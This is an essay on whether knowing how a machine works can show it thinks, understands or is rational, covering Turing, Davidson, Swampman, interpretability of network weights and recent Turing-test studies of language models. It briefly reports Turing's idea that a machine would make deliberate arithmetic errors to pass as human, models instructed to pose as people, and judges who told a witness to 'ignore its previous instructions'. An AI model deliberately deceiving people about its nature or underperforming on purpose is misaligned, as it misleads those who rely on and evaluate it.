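# Whether knowing how an intelligent program works can show that it is rational or understands

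## The question and the terms it depends on

Since the middle of the twentieth century, philosophers and computer scientists have argued about whether a machine could think, and what would show that it did. Part of the argument concerns the machine's mechanism, meaning the inner processes that turn its inputs into outputs, described without saying what they are about. A computer is much easier to inspect than a brain. Engineers can print out its program, record every step and change any part to see what happens. One might expect this to settle whether the machine thinks, or at least help a good deal.

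In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to tell which is which. The judge cannot see, touch or hear either player, so the verdict depends only on their answers, not on how the machine works.

Forty years later the American philosopher Donald Davidson replied in two essays, both in his *Problems of Rationality* (2004). He argued that typed answers give the judge too little evidence, because they leave out how the machine's words connect with things in the world. But he also held that opening the machine up would not supply the missing evidence, because someone who understood its program completely might still not know what the machine thinks, or whether it thinks at all. The puzzle is that hiding the workings seems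 to keep something important from the judge, yet it is not obvious what the judge would learn by seeing them.

### A computer that answers questions about flights

One of Davidson's examples is a computer from which a traveller can learn that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London on Tuesdays at 8:30 a.m. Does the computer know this too? Most of the terms in the debate can be explained with this example.

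Suppose the machine stores the timetable as rows of characters. The traveller types "AZ19 TUE". The machine compares these characters with the beginning of each row until it finds a match, then displays the last four characters of that row, "0830". Its program specifies this process in purely formal terms, as rules for transforming symbols or numbers. In a smaller example from Turing, an instruction to add the number in storage position 6809 to the number in position 4302, and to put the result back in 4302, might be coded as 6809430217, where the final 17 identifies the operation. The ten digits determine what the machine does with the two numbers, but not whether the numbers count passengers or pounds of butter.

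That is the difference between syntax and semantics. Syntax is the form of symbols and the rules for handling them. Syntactically, "0830" is the digits 0, 8, 3 and 0 in that order. Semantics is what symbols refer to and when they are true. Here "0830" refers to a time of day, and the row is true only if the flight leaves then. The same rules would work equally well on a wine merchant's stock list in which "AZ19" referred to a shelf and "0830" to a number of bottles.

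The traveller who reads the screen now believes that the flight leaves at 8:30. This belief is a propositional attitude, a state identified by a proposition, usually with a "that" clause. Hoping or fearing that the flight leaves at 8:30 would be a different attitude to the same proposition. Such states also have intentionality, the philosopher's word for being about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* warns against confusing this with intention in the everyday sense, since beliefs, hopes and hatreds have intentionality just as intentions do. Words and pictures have it too, in so far as people use them to convey what they have in mind. In that sense the row in the computer is about a flight, just as a printed timetable is. The disputed question is whether any state of the machine is about the flight apart from what its makers and users take the symbols to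 mean.

Davidson uses "rationality" to mean enough coherence among one thinker's beliefs, desires and actions for them to count as reasons for one another. It does not mean good sense by other people's standards. Davidson grants that many would call it irrational to climb Everest without oxygen, but he finds nothing puzzling in a climber who has gathered the facts and acts on values he really holds. He is puzzled by people whose own attitudes do not fit together. A traveller who believes the flight leaves at 8:30, wants above all to catch it, and knowingly sets out at noon is irrational in this sense. A stone is non-rational rather than irrational, since it has no attitudes that could conflict.

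If two rows in the flight computer's table give different times for the same flight, the computer may be irrational, or the table may just contain a mistake. Which it is depends on whether the rows amount to beliefs. So to decide whether a machine is rational, we first have to ask whether it has attitudes such as beliefs at all, and then how coherent they are.

Understanding, the loosest of the terms, here means a system's grasp of what words mean or of how things are related. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) point out in *Understanding Large Language Models* that the word has no agreed, rigorous definition, and they describe a recent framework by Huili Chen and colleagues that sorts the rival accounts. On ability-based accounts, a machine understands if it performs well enough. Model-based accounts also require satisfactory internal representations of the world. Choosing between them can prejudge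 whether knowing how a program works can show that it understands, because the definition makes the workings irrelevant on ability-based accounts and decisive on model-based ones.

Whether we understand a machine is also a separate question from whether the machine understands anything, though the two are easy to confuse. The engineers of a pocket calculator understand it thoroughly, but hardly anyone supposes that it grasps what a number is. People understood one another's speech for thousands of years before anybody knew what a neuron was. Whether a full explanation of a system leaves any room for the system itself to understand is a substantial question, and using the word "understand" in both cases does not answer it.

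### What there is to know about a machine

"Knowing how it works" covers several kinds of knowledge, and a person may have one without the others. The neuroscientist David Marr drew the best-known division in 1982. In Keller and Eisenmann's summary, he distinguished what problem a system solves and why, what procedure it uses to represent and solve the problem, and what physical material carries out the procedure. One procedure can have many physical forms. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a proposal for assessing consciousness in AI, gives the examples of Python code on a laptop, a program in another language on a different computer, and a person sorting index cards by hand.

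Slightly finer distinctions than Marr's help clarify the dispute between Turing and Davidson. The formal procedure needs to be separated from what its symbols stand for, because Davidson's argument depends on the difference between them. The machine's history also needs its own category.

| What one may know | In the flight computer | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Its physics | Voltages and switches in its chips | The same, on a larger scale |
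| Its code or weights | The stored instructions and the timetable rows | The software and billions of numerical weights |
| The algorithm it carries out | Match the query to a row, show the last four characters | Known in fragments |
| What its inner states stand for | "0830" stands for a departure time | Partly worked out, for some states |
| How it came to be as it is | A programmer wrote the rules and a clerk typed in the rows | Training on text, then further training |

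A language model is a neural network that its developers train to predict the next piece of text, and usually train further to answer and act. Keller and Eisenmann describe the steps it follows. The software cuts a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words ("unhappiness" might become "un", "h" and "appiness"), and turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of layers. In each layer, attention adjusts a token's vector based on the text before it, so the vector for "bat" may lose its animal features if "baseball" came earlier. Finally, the model produces a probability for every possible next token.

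The weights are the numbers that govern all these adjustments. An automatic procedure tunes them on enormous amounts of text to improve the model's predictions, so nobody chooses them one by one. Developers then train the model further on examples of following instructions, people's ratings of its answers, and often problems that it works through in intermediate text before it replies.

### Why the weights are not yet the algorithm

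In principle, anyone who has the software and all the weights can calculate a neural network's output for any input by doing a great many multiplications and additions. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls the complete record of such a calculation the "straightforward explanation" and points out that it is a formal proof that the input yields the output. Every neural network has one for every input. It is typically a bad explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating. A reader could check every line and still not know why the network produced that output.

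The word "algorithm" has two senses here. It can mean the sequence of matrix multiplications in a language model's software, which researchers know and which is the same before training, when the output is gibberish, as it is afterwards. It can also mean the procedure that the trained weights make those multiplications carry out, which is unknown. For example, a model that adds two numbers correctly might carry digits, recall sums from its training text, or use a method that people don't. Finding out which requires finding the pattern in the weights, because the software is the same in each case. Keller and Eisenmann call this the black-box problem. Researchers know the hardware, the code and the training objective, but models still show abilities that nobody predicted from these. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that neural networks blur Marr's line between procedure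 and physical realisation, so an explanation of a network may have to mix the two.

How hard it is to work out a network's algorithm from its weights depends a good deal on where the weights came from. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey et al., 2026) studied a small network for the video game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had written the network's 20,486 weights directly, without any training, and all but 815 of them were zero. The researchers then asked Astra and another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to each translate the weights back into an ordinary program without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The procedure is simple. Two units track the direction of the ball, four predict the column where it will land, and the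 next layer moves the paddle towards that column.

This network could be understood because its weights followed an existing plan. Trained networks usually have no such plan to recover, and Goworek and colleagues describe the functions of the networks' individual components as "almost impossible to disentangle". When the researchers trained networks on three new games they had designed, Astra could work out from the weights where things were on the board, but it mostly missed how the games worked.

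Someone can analyse a network's weights correctly and still misidentify what they represent. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 every weight of several small image classifiers, each with about 125,000 parameters. In a network trained on a standard collection of photographs, the model correctly found that the last layer splits the ten outputs into two groups, which are vehicles and animals. Ahmed then renumbered the outputs. The model found the same two groups in their new places, but it misidentified every pair of classes that it went on to interpret, which suggests that it had relied on the collection's familiar order of labels. It also mistook a network that classified satellite images with 99.57 per cent accuracy for one that sorted photographs of animals. Most of these results come from single runs with a single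 model, so they illustrate the problem but are weak evidence about how much a better reader could extract.

### Four claims about what the workings could show

People often confuse four claims about how knowing a machine's workings in any of these ways could bear on whether it thinks.

1. It could entail that the system thinks. Then no possible system could have those workings and fail to think. The opposite entailment, from certain workings to the absence of thought, is equally strong and needs equally strong support.

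2. It could be evidence that the system thinks. Evidence makes a conclusion more likely, and other facts may outweigh it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* defends Turing's game on these terms: success in it would give a prima facie reason to believe that intelligence is present, which is less than a logical guarantee. A discovery about a machine's insides might have the same modest standing.

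3. It could defeat the evidence of behaviour. A defeater is a fact that removes the support which some evidence would otherwise give to a conclusion. Davidson mentions the possibility that a person is secretly reading the judge's questions and typing the replies into the machine's circuits. A judge who finds this out no longer has any reason to credit the machine with the thought behind the answers. That is not yet a reason to believe that the machine has no thoughts, just as a broken smoke alarm is no proof that there is no fire.

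4. It could tell us what the system thinks. This is a separate achievement from establishing that it thinks. Anyone who has listened to strangers talking in an unknown language has been sure that there were thoughts behind the words without being able to name one.

One can accept some of these and reject others. A philosopher may deny that any description of a machine's workings entails thought and still agree that some discoveries about them would destroy our confidence that a fluent machine thinks. Davidson says that understanding a program will not "necessarily" reveal what a machine thinks or whether it thinks. Taken by itself, that sentence rules out a guarantee, but understanding the program could still provide evidence that the machine thinks or defeat the claim that it does.

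The answer may also depend on the kind of knowledge. The program alone might entail nothing about whether the machine thinks, while a record of how the machine acquired its words might be evidence that it does. Someone who says that "the mechanism" proves or disproves understanding has not yet said which facts about the machine they mean, or whether those facts are meant to entail the conclusion, provide evidence for it, or serve as a defeater.

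## Turing on machines whose workings are known

Turing first describes his game without a machine. A man and a woman sit in one room and a judge in another. The judge knows them only as X and Y and has to work out from their typed answers which is which. The man tries to mislead the judge and the woman tries to help. She can say that she is the real woman, but he can type the same thing. Then a machine takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the judge will go wrong as often as before. He substitutes this question for "Can machines think?", which he considers too meaningless to discuss. In most modern versions of the game, the judge only has to pick out the human.

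Turing hid the players' bodies and voices to separate physical from intellectual capacities, and he saw little point in dressing a thinking machine in artificial flesh. The judge also cannot ask for practical demonstrations, so nobody sees whether a player can connect a word with the thing it names. Davidson's criticism of the test starts from this limitation.

Because the players are in separate rooms from the judge, the judge also cannot see how they produce their answers. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the judge asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after about 30 seconds, receives the answer 105621. This is too small by 100, an error that could come from forgetting to carry a one. But Turing says that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes deliberately, because perfect arithmetic would give it away. The judge therefore cannot tell from the answer alone whether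 the error was accidental or deliberate.

Turing expected that a questioner could detect a shallow method by asking good questions, without opening the machine. He compares the game to an oral examination, which can show whether a candidate understands a subject or has learnt it by rote. A machine containing a recording of a Shakespeare sonnet could recite "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day", but it could not explain why "a winter's day" would be less flattering.

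### What he said about explained machines

Turing also considered what happens when somebody finds out how a machine works. His earliest remarks on this are in a 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, which the philosopher Proudfoot quotes at length in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*. Turing writes that how far we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. If we can explain and predict its behaviour, "we have little temptation to imagine intelligence". Two people may therefore disagree about whether the same object is intelligent because one of them has found out its rules.

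Proudfoot points out that the first version of the imitation game comes directly after this passage. In it, a poor chess player plays either another poor player or a "paper machine", a person carrying out a chess program by hand, and may find it hard to tell which. The person carrying out the program has all its rules on paper, while the opponent sees only the moves.

Turing returned to the subject in a BBC radio discussion in 1952. He said that once one can see cause and effect working themselves out in the brain, one regards the process as "a sort of unimaginative donkey-work" and no longer as thinking. He was talking about brains, so the remark covers people as well as machines. In the next two sentences, which Wheeler (2020) quotes in *Deceptive Appearances*, Turing said that one "might be tempted" to define thinking as "those mental processes that we don't understand", and that if that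 were right, a thinking machine would be one that did interesting things in a way we could not quite follow. He hedged both sentences, so it would be rash to treat them as his definition.

Turing makes similar remarks in his 1950 paper about people who often say that a machine could never be kind, have a sense of humour, or do something really new. He observes that describing a method by which a machine could do so makes little impression on them, because they think any such method, being mechanical, must be "really rather base".

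Turing also wanted the imitation game to admit machines that work even though their constructors cannot satisfactorily describe how they operate, because the constructors used largely experimental methods. He then restricts the game to digital computers, partly to exclude awkward cases such as a person grown from a single cell. But computers that learn raise the same possibility. He writes that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant" of what is going on inside it, while still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. Developers of language models are in a similar position today.

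### A habit of observers, or what thinking is?

Together these remarks suggest an argument:

1. We call a process thinking only while we cannot explain it.
2. Anyone who knows a machine's program can explain what the machine does.
3. So nobody who knows a machine's program will call what it does thinking.

The second premise is doubtful. Turing says machines often surprised him because he had been hasty in working out what they would do. He calls it a fallacy to suppose that someone who learns a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. The developers of language models, for example, have all the weights but know only fragments of the algorithm those weights implement.

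The first premise plausibly describes how people react. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) relates it to the "AI effect", the tendency to think that a task requires intelligence until a machine succeeds at it, and then to decide that it never did. The AI effect is a little different, since a machine's success can change people's minds even if nobody knows how the machine did it.

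The premise has strange consequences if it is used as a definition of thinking. A machine would stop thinking when an engineer finished working out its program, although nothing in the machine had changed. It might think relative to an observer who didn't know the program but not relative to one who did. Humans would also stop thinking once neuroscience fully explained the brain.

Turing does not seem to have believed that explaining a process mechanically shows it is not thinking. In the 1950 paper he compares the search for the "real" mind to peeling an onion. We find an operation that we can explain mechanically, decide that it is only a skin, strip it off and look underneath. If the last skin has nothing in it, Turing concludes that the whole mind is mechanical. Someone who thought that explained processes could not be thinking would have to conclude instead that there had never been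 a mind there. Turing admits that the analogy is not a convincing argument, but it does show which way he was inclined.

A program can be unexplained and still not think. Turing had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its next reply from the earlier ones. Hardly anyone would say that this program thinks. Turing allowed for such cases in his 1948 report, where he wrote that we also see no intelligence where there seems to be little underlying plan.

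So the argument supports a conclusion about what people will say. To conclude that a machine with a known program does not think, we would have to add that people are right to stop saying it thinks once they can explain how it works, which Turing never claims. Whether their reactions could still determine if it thinks depends on what the imitation game is supposed to test.

### Three readings of the test

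Turing's test is usually read as behaviourist, meaning that a machine that behaves intelligently enough is intelligent, whatever is going on inside. Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, objects that a behaviourist would have no reason to design this particular game. A behaviourist could simply set the machine some tasks, without counting how often a possibly gullible judge is fooled, and would have no reason to include deception or a human rival. Turing's 1948 report also gives the observer's state of mind as much weight as the object's properties, which include its behaviour.

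The philosopher James Moor proposed an inductive reading of Turing's game, in which success is good evidence that the machine has the kind of inner processes that thinking consists of, just as other people's actions are evidence that they think. Further evidence could overturn that conclusion.

Proudfoot replies that Turing was not trying to find out about inner processes. In the 1952 discussion, Turing's colleague Max Newman said that under Turing's rules one may not "go behind the scenes and criticise the method". According to Proudfoot, Turing agreed, though Wheeler says only that he did not object. This reply is not very persuasive, because a rule against looking at the workings does not show that they are irrelevant to what the judge is trying to find out. The organisers of a blind wine tasting, for example, cover the labels to prevent prejudice, even when the tasters' task is to identify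 the grape. It is harder to explain on Moor's reading why the result depends on fooling a judge.

Proudfoot thinks Turing saw intelligence as response-dependent, as some philosophers see colour. On their account, a thing is red if it looks red to normal people in normal light, and no fact about the light it reflects would be enough by itself to make it red. Similarly, on this reading of Turing, a computer thinks if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average judge in an imitation game with no restriction on topics. "In the actual world" excludes machines that could never be built, such as Block's machine with a stored reply for every possible conversation. The condition is only sufficient, so a machine that fails the test might still think.

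This explains why Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept" in 1948. Proudfoot (2014), in *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"*, argues that Turing did not mean that judgements of intelligence are irrational or arbitrary, since they also depend on the object's properties. But if she is right, no inner process could be enough for thinking, however well we understood it.

Turing's sentence is about the extent to which we *regard* something as intelligent. Wheeler, who agrees that Turing held a response-dependent view, reads "regard" as "rightly regard" and considers this reasonable. Without "rightly", the sentence describes how observers regard something and leaves open what intelligence is.

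Wheeler disagrees with Proudfoot about the kind of response-dependence involved. In the colour example, there is nothing more to being red than looking red under the right conditions. Water, by contrast, was first picked out by how it looks and tastes but turned out to be H2O, so a liquid that looks and tastes the same without being H2O is not water. Wheeler thinks Turing's view of intelligence is like the water example. When a machine fools the judge, we provisionally count it as intelligent because we presume it has whatever computational organisation underlies intelligence. If we later find that it doesn't, we can take the verdict back.

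He has three objections to treating intelligence like colour:

- Turing surely thought that an expert who refuses to credit a machine with intelligence, just because the expert can explain it, is making a mistake. On Proudfoot's account the mistake can only consist in disagreeing with the average judge, who knows less.
- The account may be circular. It explains intelligence by a judge's verdict, and reaching a verdict takes intelligence. Having a sensation of red does not require anything to be red in the same way. Wheeler regards this as a threat and doesn't claim that it is fatal.
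- Nothing that we discovered inside a machine could count against a verdict in its favour.

The last objection seems right to me as a matter of philosophy, but it is less clear that Wheeler's alternative is Turing's.

Its main support in the text is the phrase about the properties of the object. None of the remarks quoted above mentions a hidden organisation that all intelligent things share.

### Would a judge who knew the workings judge better?

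For a behaviourist, knowing how a machine works should make no difference to the verdict. On Moor's reading, this knowledge should help, because it is more evidence. On Proudfoot's reading, it disqualifies the judge, just as wearing tinted glasses disqualifies someone from judging the colours of a painting. Turing said in 1952 that the judge should not be an expert about machines, and around 1951 he wanted the schoolmaster of a learning machine to be someone "forbidden any detailed knowledge of the inner workings".

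The comparison with tinted glasses is awkward, though, because they distort what we see, whereas the informed judge has learnt something true about the machine. Gonçalves explains the rule more simply, by saying that Turing expected experts to be prejudiced and to explain the intelligence away. Prejudice is a reason to keep experts off a jury, but it doesn't make their knowledge irrelevant. On Wheeler's reading, an expert could do better than the average judge by noticing that a machine lacks the right organisation, or worse by dismissing as unintelligent whatever can be explained.

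### How language models have done

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran the game with 126 students and 158 people recruited online. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. The researchers gave some of the language models only brief instructions to pass as human. They told others to also play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple written rules. They analysed 1,023 games.

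| System | Persona | Games in which the judge chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

With a persona, GPT-4.5 seemed more human than the humans did. In a later round with 15-minute conversations, the newer GPT-5 also reached at least 50 per cent, the researchers' standard for passing. Turing's own standard was how often a man fools the judge in the original game. He also predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a forecast, not the criterion. Even the two models at 36 and 38 per cent fulfilled that forecast.

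These figures are a problem for the response-dependent reading. A page of instructions doubled GPT-4.5's score without changing its weights. LLaMa with a persona won 65 per cent of its games against the online judges and 45 per cent against the students, so the result depends a good deal on who counts as an average judge. ELIZA, whose rules anyone can read, did about as well as GPT-4o, a far more complicated system, so we can infer very little from the score alone about the kind of mechanism that produced it.

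Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, which is less common in training text. Their 36 judges questioned ChatGPT 5.2 and a human in games of 30 to 100 minutes. Of these judges, 17 chose correctly, 16 chose wrongly and 3 were undecided. With so few judges, the study could have missed a modest ability to tell the two apart. Many judges were misled because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human.

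A machine's answers may still differ from a person's when human judges cannot tell them apart. In a study with 3,824 human participants, *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026), people saw pairs of written answers to questions about short stories, one by a person and one by a GPT model. The judges' sensitivity, where zero is guessing, fell from between 1.1 and 1.4 against GPT-4 to between 0.3 and 0.8 against GPT-5. Yet GPT-5 scored about 2 when judging its own answers against human ones, and a simple statistical model using features such as typing errors and punctuation separated them with 92.5 per cent accuracy. In *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which used whole dialogues, the best language model picked out the human one 78 per cent of the time. These results weaken the inductive argument that a machine that passes the test has inner processes similar to a person's, since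 passing does not even establish that the outputs are similar. Speech is also still harder to fake than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges classified spoken dialogues correctly about 73 per cent of the time.

Evidence is mixed on whether informed judges are better at spotting the machine. Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, found that people who knew more about language models were more accurate, but their 2026 experiments showed no consistent effect. The most successful judges in the 2026 experiments typed nonsense or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. In the Finnish study, judgements based on what language models can and cannot do were right somewhat more often than wrong, but the difference was just short of statistical significance.

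All of this is knowledge of how language models tend to behave, which is much less than knowing how they work. It can help a judge win the imitation game, for example by recognising the machine's punctuation. But Turing's remarks are about whether the machine thinks, and the judge may still have no idea about that.

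## Davidson's objection to Turing's test

The judges' success in these experiments often depended on slang and punctuation. Davidson thought such tricks a distraction from the question of what thought is, so in "Turing's Test" (1990) he modifies the test before criticising it. He removes the human rival and gives the judge a single object that produces what look like English sentences. The judge has to decide whether the object is thinking. Davidson admits that his version is a worse measure of how well a computer imitates a person. But a machine might think and still be easy to tell from a person. Turing's scoring also has odd results. Davidson remarks that even a pebble connected to the terminal might do quite well, because the judge could mistake its silence for bad temper.

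Davidson objects that Turing's test gives the judge too little evidence of the kind anyone can observe. He accepts Turing's reliance on such evidence, which is all we have for other people too.

### Whose thought is behind the answers?

Normally we can tell that someone thinks without knowing anything in particular that they think. We see a human being, and that is enough. Turing's judge has only the words. From there Davidson's argument runs roughly as follows:

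1. The judge's only evidence that the object thinks would be that it means something by its words.
2. The judge can tell that it means something only by telling what it means.
3. To tell what it means, the judge must find out how its words connect with things and events in the world.
4. Typed answers do not reveal that connection.
5. So the judge cannot tell whether the object thinks.

Davidson grants that somebody's thought must be responsible for good answers, because they are in correct English, fit the questions and show knowledge of the world, which is too much to put down to accident. But the thought may not be the object's. The organisers can rule out a hidden person typing the replies by truthfully telling the judge that the object works on its own. It is harder to rule out that the thought is the programmer's. The clerk who typed the timetable into the flight computer, for example,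 knew what a flight was, so a traveller is right to read "0830" as a departure time even if the computer means nothing by it.

The second step seems to conflict with the fact that we can be sure strangers speaking an unknown language mean something. Davidson answers that we know they are people, so we assume they learned their words in the usual way. That is fair, but the step then depends on the judge knowing little about the object. A judge with reliable information about how the object learned its words might have reason to think it meant something before translating any of them.

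The fourth step is slightly too strong, because the judge and the object do share a small piece of the world, the conversation itself. If the judge keeps asking how many commas the last question contained, and the object keeps giving the right number, then the object's use of "comma" depends on something that both can observe. This doesn't help with "dog", because dogs, like most of what we talk about, are outside the conversation.

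### Bringing the object into the open

Davidson argues that Turing's test fails because "it does not allow enough of what is outside to be observed". He asks to see more of the machine's behaviour and surroundings, rather than its inner workings. The judge should be able to watch the machine respond to things that the judge can see too. If it says "dog" when a dog walks past, says it again for a dog of another breed, and does not say it for a cat, the judge begins to learn what the word means when the machine uses it.

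Davidson elsewhere calls this three-way arrangement triangulation, after the surveyor's method of fixing a position from two known points. According to his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that in the most basic cases a belief is about whatever causes it. He also thought that we identify this cause by finding what two creatures both respond to while also responding to each other.

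The object's body therefore matters, which Turing had denied, because an interpreter needs to see what the object's words respond to. Some of Searle's critics also proposed putting the computer in a robot, but for a different reason. Davidson does not care what the body is made of. If his best friend turned out to be made of silicon, he says, he would change his mind about what people can be made of and still think his friend was a person. The details of the sense organs matter little too, since blind people perceive many of the same things as sighted people. But an object that differed too much from us in size, mobility or what it could perceive would be hard to interpret, and Davidson thinks this limits thought itself as well as our knowledge of it. He thinks thoughtfulness comes in degrees, as it does in a growing child.

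Davidson still agrees with Turing on what he considers the main point, that the only test for thought and meaning is whether a human interpreter can make sense of the object. He thinks Turing's mistake was to deprive the interpreter of information.

### Dogs, cogs and Swampman

Suppose the judge watches for a long time and finds that the object uses its words exactly as the judge does. That would settle what a person meant, but Davidson thinks it would not settle what a computer meant, because somebody may have given the computer a program and sensors that make it say "That's a dog" whenever a dog is in range. The maker used knowledge of dogs to build it, but the computer itself may have none.

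Davidson illustrates the point with an example adapted from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Cogs are imaginary creatures that look and behave just like dogs but are a different kind of animal. A man who has met only cogs, and who learned the word "dog" from them, sees a dog for the first time and says "That's a dog". His present habits of speech are the same as ours, but his word applies to cogs, so what he has said is false. Davidson concludes that a computer that has never encountered a dog cannot mean dog by "dog", and adds that there is no reason to think it means anything at all.

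The example doesn't support that last addition. The man has a history with cogs, which makes his word mean something different from ours. The computer has no such history with anything. To conclude that its word means nothing, we would also have to accept that only past encounters could give it a meaning. Davidson does believe this: "Thought and meaning require a history of a particular sort." But this premise is much stronger than the claim that a judge needs to know an object's past to interpret it. One could accept the claim about the judge's evidence, which is enough to defeat Turing's test, and reject the premise about thought.

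Davidson had defended the stronger premise three years earlier with a thought experiment. Lightning destroys his body in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. This Swampman walks home, greets Davidson's friends in what sounds like English, and goes on to write philosophy, and nobody can tell the difference. Davidson says that Swampman cannot recognise anyone, since he has never met anyone before, and cannot mean house by "house", since he never learned the word. Davidson doubts that Swampman has any thoughts. He explains in a footnote that an object made by accident or by engineers could think, and that Swampman just needs time to acquire a causal history.

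Many philosophers find this hard to believe. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* calls them "Swampman intuitionists", because they have the intuition that such a duplicate would have states with content from the start. The intuition is stronger for some states than for others. Nobody can remember a wedding they did not attend, however vividly they picture it, so Swampman does not remember Davidson's wedding. But if it starts to rain and Swampman puts up an umbrella, the obvious explanation is that he believes it is raining and wants to stay dry. This explanation predicts what he does next as well as it would for Davidson. If he has no beliefs that afternoon but has some a month later, it is hard to say what has changed that could matter so much.

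Swampman also causes trouble for Davidson's agreement with Turing. If interpretation is the only test, Swampman should pass, because his neighbours interpret him without difficulty, yet Davidson holds that he fails. Davidson could answer that the neighbours are relying on a false assumption about Swampman's past, but then that past decides the matter, rather than their success in interpreting him. *Swampman, response-dependence, and meaning* (2012) credits Ernest Lepore and Kirk Ludwig with noticing that the example conflicts with Davidson's general account of interpretation, and argues that the conflict goes deeper than they saw. Davidson's criticism of Turing's test does not need the example. According to the Stanford entry, he came to regret using it, and its fame is out of proportion to its small place in his work.

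### Would missing links leave a mind empty?

Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, accepts that some concepts require causal links but denies that thinking does. His version of Swampman is Robo-John, who behaves exactly like an ordinary man called John but came together by chance in a sandstorm. When Robo-John says "Plato was wise", he is not referring to Plato, because he has no causal link to Plato. Kuczynski agrees with Davidson about this, and also agrees that Turing was wrong to treat the right behaviour as enough for thought. But he argues that a thinker who lacks the concept of Plato may still have many other concepts to think with.

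He asks us to consider a brain kept alive in a vat, with no normal connection to the world. It could dream, and a dreamer is thinking even when dreaming of a pink elephant that does not exist. If you discovered that you were such a brain, you would conclude that your concept of Plato had always been empty. But you would hardly conclude the same about your concept of a leg, because having that concept means knowing what legs do. You would also be just as good at mathematics as before.

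Kuczynski's more general proposal concerns what he calls purely existential propositions. "Toonces is chasing Fido" is about a particular cat and a particular dog, so only someone with a suitable link to them can think it. "A creature with pointy ears is chasing a creature with floppy ears" isn't about any particular animal. If we could replace every particular thing in a thought with a description like this, a brain could have the resulting thought whatever its past. If a follower of Davidson insists that even "ears" and "chasing" require causal links, Kuczynski says we should stop defining intelligence as the ability to handle propositions, because a disembodied duplicate of Einstein's brain would obviously not be stupid.

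Kuczynski's best examples are numbers and logic, since nobody has causal dealings with the number seven. They show how much Davidson would have to prove before saying that an object without the usual history means nothing at all. The dreams are less convincing, because people who dream of pink elephants have usually seen pictures of elephants and pink things, and so have the sort of history Davidson asks for. Kuczynski needs the case of a brain that never had such a history, and there he relies mostly on what seems obvious to him. Knowing what legs do also involves knowing about standing, walking and the ground. Davidson thinks a creature must have a great many beliefs to have any, and would ask where all of these came from.

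The retreat from propositions also creates a problem, because a duplicate of Einstein who grasped no propositions would have no beliefs or desires to be coherent or incoherent. He might be intelligent in some sense, but he could not be rational in Davidson's. Kuczynski's criticism leaves much of Davidson's 1990 essay intact. Davidson says that nothing in his argument suggests that a computer might not think. He concludes that the judge can't find out from the test whether it does, and Robo-John's possible talent for arithmetic does not change that conclusion.

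### Does text count as history?

Davidson complained that we have no basis for guessing how a computer acquired its habits of speech unless somebody tells us or we watch it for long enough. The developers of a language model can tell us quite a lot, because they chose the training text and the training procedure. The dispute is over whether training is the right sort of history.

Some of Davidson's statements suggest that a language model could meet his objection through text alone, and others suggest that it could not. He says that a thought about stars, squid or sawdust must trace back "somehow" to samples of them. A model's word "squid" does trace back to squid, through text by people who have seen them. He also says that you do not know a person you have never seen, talked to or corresponded with, which suggests that letters can be enough. But he requires numerous connections between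 a speaker's words and the speaker's experiences, and he says that an artefact must have learned from causal interactions with the world. Akoğlan, in *Dil, Düşünce ve Turing* (2024), stresses Davidson's view that thought is social and belongs to creatures who communicate in a shared world, and concludes that language models do not overcome his objection.

The case for the models starts from how little a person needs to know to refer to something. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" with a student, Luke, who texts the same words. Luke has read only one short sentence about the mathematician Peano, and it is false, because Gödel proved this. Even so, Luke has said something false about Peano, whereas the ants have said nothing, because Luke picked up the name from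 a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. A language model trained on the same sentence picked up the name from the same community. Mandelkern and Linzen also imagine Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen. If he learned to converse through it, most people would say that he could refer to Peano.

They present this as a reply to the objection that symbols alone can never yield reference, not as proof that a model's words do refer. Whether the words refer depends on whether the model belongs to the speech community, which they leave open. They also distinguish whether a model's words refer from whether the model itself does. This distinction is crucial for Davidson, because he had already allowed that a judge may rightly take the words on the screen to have a meaning while the object means nothing by them. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* takes a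 similar position. It denies that a model's names belong to the human chains of communication, but holds that the model's outputs can derive meaning from the intentions behind its design.

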